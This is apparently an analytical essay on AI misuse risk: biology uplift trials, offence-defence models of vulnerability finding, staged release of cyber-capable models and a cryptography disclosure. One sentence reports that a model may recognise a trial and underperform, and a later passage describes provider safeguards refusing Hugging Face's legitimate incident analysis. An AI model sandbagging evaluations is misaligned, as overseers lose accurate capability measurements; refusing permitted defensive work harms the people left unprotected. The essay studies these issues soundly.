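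In June 1995 the Senate passed a narrower version, which applied only to people who intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime. House and Senate negotiators dropped it the following year and asked the Justice Department for a study instead. The department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions from reference books, the underground press or the internet. It also found circumstantial evidence that defendants in a number of crimes had relied on such material, and law enforcement agencies expected published instructions to go on playing "a significant role". In 1999 Congress created the offence, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. It covers people who teach bomb-making with the intention of furthering a federal crime of violence, or who know that the person they are teaching plans one.

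The Justice Department's findings count against the view that public information is harmless, since criminals were apparently using instructions that anyone could get. But the department did not estimate how many of those crimes would have failed without a particular website, which someone who wants to take down that website needs to know.

The precedent is also an imperfect guide to AI. The 1999 law requires intent or knowledge, and a company that serves millions of strangers usually has neither about any one of them. The law could apply to a person who uses a chatbot to train an accomplice, but it gives the government no power over which models a company may release. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not turn to extraordinary interventions by default. The episode supports them insofar as Congress found a way to punish dangerous teaching without banning the information.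 Whether that was enough depends on how much the information adds, which nobody measured at the time.

### Marginal risk and the hardest step

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for measuring it in 2024, in a paper on open-weight models called *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first names a specific threat, then establishes how much of that risk exists already and what defences people have against it, and only then looks for evidence of what the model adds. In its simplest form:

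marginal risk = P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI)

Suppose, for example, that a harmful project has four steps, and that a person without AI has a 0.5 chance of completing the first. The chances of completing the second, third and fourth, for someone who reaches each one, are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4. The chance of completing the whole project is the product of these four numbers, 0.003.

If AI makes success at the first step certain, the overall chance doubles to 0.006. If it instead raises the chance of success at the third step from 0.05 to 0.2 and helps with nothing else, the overall chance quadruples to 0.012. The person would still fail at the third step four times out of five, so an observer might easily think the AI was not much use.

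Suppose the first step is finding the information. People who say it is already available are claiming, in effect, that the chance of completing this step was never as low as 0.5. If a determined person can find what they need nine times out of ten, even a perfect search tool raises the overall chance of success by only about 11%. They may well be right, but this doesn't affect the third step. The dispute is therefore about whether AI helps with the hardest part of the work or only with looking things up.

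Improvements that each look minor can also add up. If AI raises the chance of success at each of the four steps by a fifth, the overall chance slightly more than doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The example also assumes that the person gets only one try at each step. An AI that made failed attempts cheaper or quicker could therefore add to the risk without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

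Marginal risk is a difference between two probabilities, and nobody can observe either of them for a catastrophe that has not happened. Researchers instead measure something more modest called uplift, the gain in people's ability to do a task when they have AI. They usually run a randomised trial in which some participants get AI and a control group gets only the internet. Such trials are still the exception. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses comparing AI with existing tools but finds that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

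### What the trials found

The early trials, from 2024, dealt only with plans on paper. RAND, a research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tabulates uplift estimates, records no significant uplift in that study. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of a group of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those who had the model scored less than one point out of ten higher for accuracy, which was not a statistically significant difference. Critics of special control often cited both results, which was reasonable at the time, but the models tested are now several generations old.

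*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a laboratory, held at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could search the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The staff who marked their work didn't know which group each sample came from.

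Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These numbers are too small for the internet group's lead to mean anything, but the AI group clearly did not pull far ahead. The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, with a larger share of its members completing the step in 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. It also succeeded about six days sooner on one core task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

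The participants did not find AI especially helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the one task where enough people succeeded for the researchers to check, those who used the models most did no better than the rest.

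Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so some must have ignored or spoiled good answers.

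*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls two trials from February 2026, including Active Site's, the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory with evidence. The only other notable laboratory trial was a pilot with ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Those with AI did slightly better, but a group of ten is too small to show much more than that such a trial is feasible.

Taken at face value, these results support a qualified version of the argument from availability. In 2025, AI helped novices a great deal with questions they could answer on a computer but only a little with laboratory work. If laboratory work is the hardest step, the risk AI added by helping novices was small.

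### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A later study of the same participants complicates the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge. One of the core tasks began with choosing components from a list, which takes analysis on a computer and no manual skill. In the original results, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of them finished the task, so it looked as though nearly everyone had good instructions and most had failed at the manual work.

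Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested the right components along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right components, and only 29 of those also chose a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage is 21% when counted from the 56 and 41% when counted from the 29.

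The models had therefore often given bad advice at a step where they should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished this task instead of 12.

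That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who chose wrongly would have failed even with the right choice. Even by that estimate, most people with a workable plan did not carry it out. The reanalysis shows that tacit knowledge was one of several obstacles. Better models have since partly removed another obstacle, and researchers would need a new trial to measure how much that helps users.

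SecureBio's scientists also think people use the phrase "tacit knowledge" too loosely. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can pick up simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest routes to misuse need only the more basic skills. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

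The Active Site trial gives this view some support. Specialists had expected novices to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet group managed it, compared with 68.8% of the AI group. But students in a competition have teachers, proper equipment and no need for secrecy, so their success is a poor guide to what one person could do in hiding.

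This finding also shows how easily people misread the argument from availability. If novices can learn laboratory skills from videos, the chance of harm without AI is already higher, so AI adds less risk than its critics fear, even though the total risk is higher. Public access to the information is a reason not to blame AI, but no reason to feel safe. It also strengthens the case for defences that work against any attacker, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

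### Whether novices are the right people to test

Researchers usually test novices because a lack of know-how is the most obvious barrier between an ordinary person and a biological weapon. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training could gain more from AI than novices, since they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists already know the fundamentals, so they would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

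The distinction matters because marginal risk is the absolute increase in the chance of success, not the proportional increase. An expert attempting the same four-step project might have chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 at the successive steps, or about 0.13 overall. If AI doubles the third number, the overall chance rises by 0.13. The novice whose third step went from 0.05 to 0.2 quadrupled their overall chance, but it rose by only 0.009. One assisted expert therefore adds about as much risk as 14 assisted novices. Novices would still add more risk in total if those willing to cause a catastrophe outnumbered willing experts by more than 14 to one, but nobody has good figures for either group.

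Anthropic ran its own trial with experts when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The evaluators did not judge even the best plan fully workable. The difference is the clearest published sign of uplift from a recent model, and it was reported by a company with commercial reasons to find little. However, the trial tested only written plans, and the Active Site trial shows that a plan can be far from a result.

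Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. In each, scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. This doesn't prove that any of them meant harm, and scientists naturally ask most of the advanced questions about biology. Still, a policy based only on trials with undergraduates would not account for these users.

Trials of experts doing lab work would fill the gap, but they are hard to arrange. One of the researchers behind the Active Site trial explains in an essay for METR that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for original research than for a known procedure, and that the work needs stricter supervision. The essay recommends starting pilot studies now. Until someone completes such trials, the finding that AI gives little uplift applies only to novices, though people often repeat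 it without that qualification.

### How much a null result shows

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned theirs on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A panel of specialists and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. So few people in either group completed the tasks that the trial lost much of its statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

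These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the null result should change someone's mind. Someone might start out thinking that AI is equally likely to double a novice's odds or to have no effect. A trial like this one would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time if there were none. The null result should therefore lower that person's probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative is a tripling of the odds, which is roughly what the researchers had planned for, the probability falls from 50% to about 22%.

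The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one, so it doesn't prove that AI doesn't help novices. The METR essay reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory with everything they needed and let them work on each task separately. A real attacker would first have to get the equipment and materials without attracting attention, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that society can intervene at these steps. On the other hand, the participants had only a four-hour lesson in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A motivated person with more practice might get more help from the same models.

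The Active Site trial also tested older models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from written tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the leading models scored about 30% on a test of practical virology in 2024 and 52% in 2026, compared with 22% for human experts. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many such tests no longer distinguish between models because all the models do well. The recent improvement is concentrated in difficult tasks, which specialists believe are more relevant to real danger.

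Higher test scores don't necessarily mean more uplift. Models were already beating virologists at troubleshooting questions in early 2025, before the novices at Active Site gained so little from using them. Test scores could also understate what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may recognise a trial and underperform in it, and suggests this as a possible reason why a newer Claude model seemed to give less uplift than expected. The paper describes uplift in biology as ambiguous, uneven and different at each stage of the work.

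The evidence for premise 2, as it applies to novices and biological weapons, can fairly be described as weak in 2025 and stronger by an unknown amount in late 2026. It is enough to justify cheap measures such as more trials, but far too weak on its own to justify a halt to development. This conclusion does not extend to hacking, where the model can do the work itself.

More trials would not be expensive by industry standards. The METR essay puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, within the range that developers of biology tests spend. The trial also took a team of four more than a year. The essay proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

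### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk has a further weakness when developers use it to decide on releases one at a time. The chance of harm without the new model depends on what else is available, including all earlier models. OpenAI made such a comparison when it prepared its first open-weight model in years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that because a developer can do so little after publishing weights, the company put extra emphasis on "differential harm", the change in what malicious people could do compared with existing technology. OpenAI tested the model against three Chinese open-weight models and several closed ones.

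Suppose each new release raises the existing risk by 20%. Every developer can truthfully report that its model makes only a modest difference, and a regulator who objects only to increases above 25% will approve every release. The risk is about 2.5 times its original level after five releases (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49) and more than six times after ten.

The baseline has moved a long way. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's knowledge of biology with that of 12 other open models and concludes that releasing it has a limited effect on the risk of biological weapons. The comparison makes this plausible, but all 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on one test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, while the reference score for human experts was 31%. A model that adds little to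 that group could still add a great deal to what people had in 2023, when no open-weight model came close to such scores.

Reflection has not made a logical error. If a dozen similar models are already on people's computers, withholding one more would change very little, so the latest baseline is the right one for a developer deciding about its own model. It is the wrong one for a legislature deciding whether to have a rule. A rule that covered every developer from the beginning would have prevented most of the cumulative increase, even though restraint by any one of them would have prevented almost none of it. (Whether a government could make such a rule work on developers in other countries is a separate difficulty.)

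A fixed baseline avoids the problem. A regulator could compare each new model with the tools that existed on a chosen date, or with no AI at all, and limit the total added risk. But the regulator would then blame a latecomer for risks its competitors had created, and might block a release that makes no practical difference. It therefore makes sense to use both a fixed baseline, to judge how worried to be about AI as a whole, and a baseline of the latest available tools, to assess what a particular restriction would achieve.

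Developers must also decide which existing models count as available. A closed model may contain as much knowledge as an open one but refuse to answer dangerous questions, and its developer can suspend suspicious users. An open-weight developer that includes closed models in the baseline treats safeguarded information as freely available, which makes its own release look safer than it is. The size of this error depends on how well the safeguards work.

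The comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a check at publication doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, because other people can retrain it and weaken its protections. It advises developers to test again whenever they make a material change to the model's training, tools or form of release. This is good advice for the next version, but retesting cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

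METR's proposal for trials every six months has the same limitation, which the essay acknowledges. It works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. A mistaken estimate of marginal risk lasts a few months with a closed model but is permanent with an open-weight one, which also becomes part of the baseline that the next developer uses.

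## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Biology trials tested how much a model helps a person who still has to do the work. In hacking, a model can do much of the work itself, but network defenders can use the same model. The offence-defence balance therefore affects both how much harm AI could do (premise 1) and how much would be lost by restricting it (premise 4).

### The history of flaw-finding tools

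A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended, such as reading a hospital's records. Finding one can help either attackers or defenders. An attacker who finds it before the developer does has a "zero day", but a developer who finds it first can write a patch, and attackers can't use the flaw against users who have installed the patch.

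Kapoor and Narayanan argue, in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that society has already been through one such change. Fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which work through the paths a program could take, have for years found far more vulnerabilities than people could find unaided. Anyone could download them, including defenders, so they became core defensive tools. Most of the funding came from cyberdefence organisations. Defenders also had deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested, and governments did not have to restrict the tools.

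Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines on the early internet. They think government help with security might have reduced the damage. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

The precedent has two weaknesses. First, the older tools were superhuman at some kinds of search but poor at others. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The fact that society absorbed fuzzers does not show that it can absorb a tool that finds what they miss. Second, a fuzzer leaves a person to work out how to exploit a flaw, whereas Mythos Preview developed many of its exploits without human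 guidance. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves thought it plausible that agents would upset the balance in cybersecurity, and they considered the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action.

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues for calm based on the history of technology as a whole. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict suggests some stability, but objects that such deaths do not measure the balance. People who feel exposed may spend more on defence or avoid fighting, so the death rate could stay flat even if attacking became much easier.

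### A simple model

Suppose that an attacker and a defender search the same program separately, and that each finds any given flaw with probability p, whatever the other finds. The defender fixes everything it finds. A flaw is then open to attack only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not, so the open share of all flaws is

p × (1 − p).

Better tools raise p, the chance of finding a given flaw, for both attackers and defenders. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the share of flaws that attackers find and defenders have not fixed becomes p × (1 − 0.5p).

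| Chance of finding a flaw (p) | Open share if defenders fix all they find | Open share if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.495 |

When tools are poor, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly help attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. When tools are very good, a defender who fixes every flaw they find leaves almost nothing to attack. But if the defender fixes only half of those flaws, the share open to attack keeps rising until the tools find every flaw (p = 1).

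The open share can fall as p rises only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix a fraction f, the open share peaks at p = 1/(2f), which is below 1 only when f is more than a half. Even then, people may end up worse off than they began. Defenders have to fix about 91% of the flaws they find for the open share to be smaller at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.2.

The case of complete fixing is a version of a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and calculated the expected number of zero days as

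min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where N is the number of flaws and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in expected discoveries. If both efforts equal pN, the result is N × p(1 − p). Garfinkel and Dafoe call the rise and fall "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive, and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army that can fortify only half a border leaves the invader a gap to walk through, so fortifying all of it is far more than twice as effective.

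They list conditions that together produce the pattern. Defenders must eventually be able to cover every point of attack, and covering a point must reduce the attacker's success there to about zero. If half the known flaws go unfixed, the second condition isn't met, so the curve never turns down.

Both models assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If the two sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude the same about automated tools, and therefore call the short-run effect of these tools ambiguous. Both models also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the search. Their optimistic long-run result depends on defenders finding most flaws faster than new ones appear, and AI now writes a lot of new code.

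Other assumptions in the model favor the defender. It assumes both sides are equally skilled, although a school's part-time technician may face a foreign intelligence service. It counts a flaw as closed when the developer fixes it, although users may not install the patch for months. It also measures the share of flaws that remain open, but an intruder may need only one. If a system has 1,000 flaws, a share of 0.09 means 90 are still open.

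Nobody can observe p, because nobody knows how many flaws there are, but Mozilla's experience gives a rough indication. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. If the two versions were about equally flawed, the earlier search found less than a tenth of the flaws, which puts p near the left of the curve, where better tools help attackers. If a much better model scanned the same code and found very little, that would suggest defenders were approaching the right of the curve.

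### Project Glasswing

Attackers and defenders have the same chance, p, of finding a flaw only if they get the tools at the same time. Suppose defenders get them first, so that their chance rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while the attackers' stays at 0.2. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the share of flaws that attackers find and defenders haven't fixed falls from 0.16 to 0.02. It rises to 0.09 when attackers catch up, but never reaches the peak of 0.25 that it would if both sides improved together. If defenders fix only half the flaws they find, the share drops to 0.11 and then climbs to 0.495, the same level it would have reached without the head start.

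Anthropic tried to give defenders such a lead. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would offer Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software instead of making it generally available. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. About 150 more organisations were due to join in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

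By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the initial update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

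Maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic found them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reporting because they could not keep up. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the open-source flaws it had found to prove real and serious, so only about one in 50 was known to have been patched.

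Using 14% as a permanent value of f in the model would be unfair, because many of the reports were recent, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But the fraction that matters is the one defenders reach before attackers get a comparable AI model, and in open-source software it started far below half. Mozilla, which fixes its own code with its own staff, was in a much better position. A head start therefore helped most where defenders already had spare engineers.

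In August, more than four months after Glasswing began, over 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The restriction had given defenders more time, but much of the infrastructure that people most want to protect was still not ready.

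OpenAI took a similar approach days later. It planned a broad release of its Astra model but initially limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals. These cases show that developers can release access in stages without a licensing law, at least while only a few of them have the capability.

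It remains an open question when a temporary restriction should end. Anthropic said in May that it would release models of this class generally once it had built much stronger safeguards against misuse. That condition concerns the company's own product, and Anthropic could meet it long before a rural hospital has installed its patches. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing important but insufficient, partly because open-weight models are only months behind.

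### The December cryptography disclosure

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to change their encryption faster.

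Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

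The case for temporary secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws, because defenders can adopt an existing replacement without knowing how the attack works. Withholding the method therefore hinders them less than it hinders attackers. The secrecy can also end once enough systems have switched. But a broken standard affects all its users at once, and changing it takes far longer than installing a patch.

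Finding a weakness in a cryptographic scheme before anyone depends on it helps defenders almost exclusively. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

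Secrecy can also hurt defenders. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the public had to work from hints, and fears that panic will push organisations into rushed migrations that take down important systems. Experts soon began to infer what was affected from the methods the NSA had told operators to remove. Attackers can read the same guidance and learn where to look from any warning specific enough to be useful to defenders.

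The dispute has since moved from whether to restrict publication to whether to restrict the research itself. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. They also said the agency is considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. The agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

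A short pause could be sensible, since a spy could steal any new finding before the migration is complete. A long pause is harder to defend. The joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third could too, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. In the model's terms, a pause that binds only American laboratories lowers the defenders' chance of finding a flaw but does not change a foreign attacker's chance.

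A right to see findings first would also favour the NSA. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into other people's, so it would benefit from some weaknesses staying secret. Soghoian wants NIST, the civilian standards institute, to speak for the government instead.

### Safeguards that also block defenders

Safeguards can block legitimate work even when everyone agrees on their purpose. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, and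 the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that people cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious material during an incident. His business is built on open models and he has long opposed restricting them, so his general conclusion deserves some caution. But the blocked requests are a concrete failure, and GLM-5.2 completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

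In the simple model, the effect of such failures depends on how many flaws defenders fix. Suppose a clumsy safeguard lowers both sides' chance of finding a flaw from 0.9 to 0.5. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the share left open to attack rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the safeguard makes people less safe. If they fix only half of them, the share falls from 0.495 to 0.375, so the safeguard helps. Investigating a break-in is a different task from finding flaws, but it also suffers if the defender's tools stop working.

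Vetting defenders in advance, as Anthropic does with its tiers, would deal with much of the complaint. It works best for a company with a security team that thinks to apply before an attack. A small charity that discovers an intruder in its network probably hasn't been approved, and may also lack the hardware or skill to run a large open model.

### Why biology may differ

Kapoor and Narayanan extend their argument from software to biology, where attackers need materials and equipment that society can make harder to get. Hackers face few comparable obstacles, so in this respect biology favours defenders more than software does.

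The comparison with software fails once an attack has begun, because biological defenses take longer to deploy. A developer can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to pass clinical trials and be manufactured, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public a record 11 months or so after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer. Protective equipment needs no new invention, but somebody still has to manufacture, store and distribute it. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon without shortening most of these steps by much.

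Biology also seems to lack the conditions that eventually give software defenders the advantage as both sides invest more. A developer can permanently fix the finite number of flaws in a program, but nobody can protect the human body against every possible pathogen, and vaccines usually reduce harm without eliminating it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work, but their example of missile defence illustrates the difficulty. If ten missiles each face one interceptor that works 80% of the time, two get through on average. If both sides have 100, 20 get through. More investment on both sides keeps favouring the attacker because the same share of missiles gets through at every scale. An infectious disease could be worse, since one infection can lead to many more.

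Sharing knowledge also helps defenders less in biology than in software. A developer who learns of a software flaw can fix it, which is why the industry has a routine for disclosure. A description of a more dangerous pathogen may help scientists prepare, but they can't issue a patch, so the history of fuzzers is a weaker argument for free access to the most capable tools.

Defenders would therefore use a temporary restriction differently in cybersecurity and biology. Six months was ample time for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but the fastest vaccine in history took about twice as long. Governments would get more from the same six months by stockpiling masks and tightening the screening of DNA orders, because neither requires them to know which pathogen an attacker will choose.

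## The argument that powerful AI will spread whatever governments do

A head start for defenders ends when attackers get a comparable model. Some critics of special control believe this always happens soon and that restrictions therefore achieve little. They dispute premise 3, that controls can prevent the harm or delay it long enough to matter, but they can accept everything supporters say about the size of the danger.

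The argument has four premises. First, the methods for building powerful models are widely known. Second, the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. Third, rivals will not stop because one company or country does. Fourth, open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, so any capability that one company withholds soon becomes available to everyone.

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use most of these premises to argue against nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. They expect such a policy for AI to erode constantly, because rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months. They also think it is brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had prepared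 no other defence.

### How closely open-weight models follow

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI trusts the network comparison less because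 it had fewer networks than tasks.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28, while the closed model it roughly matched cost $12.50.

These results support the premises about cost and about how closely others follow the leaders, but only for hacking. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Future lags may also differ from past ones. At the same pace, an open-weight model would have been expected to match April's Claude Mythos Preview between August and November, but AISI declined to predict this because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed.

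### Computing power as a bottleneck

Few developers have reached the frontier, even though the methods are widely known. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant AI models from 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain. French and British researchers read the same papers as everyone else, so something other than published knowledge must be scarce, and chips are the obvious candidate.

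Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The group counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power Horinger's buildings could use, then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). It put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 7% of Colossus 2's. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, which would be about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

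China could make up for smaller sites by having more of them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much narrower gap. But those totals include data centres of every kind, many of which have no AI chips. Chip production is a better guide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's output provides only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

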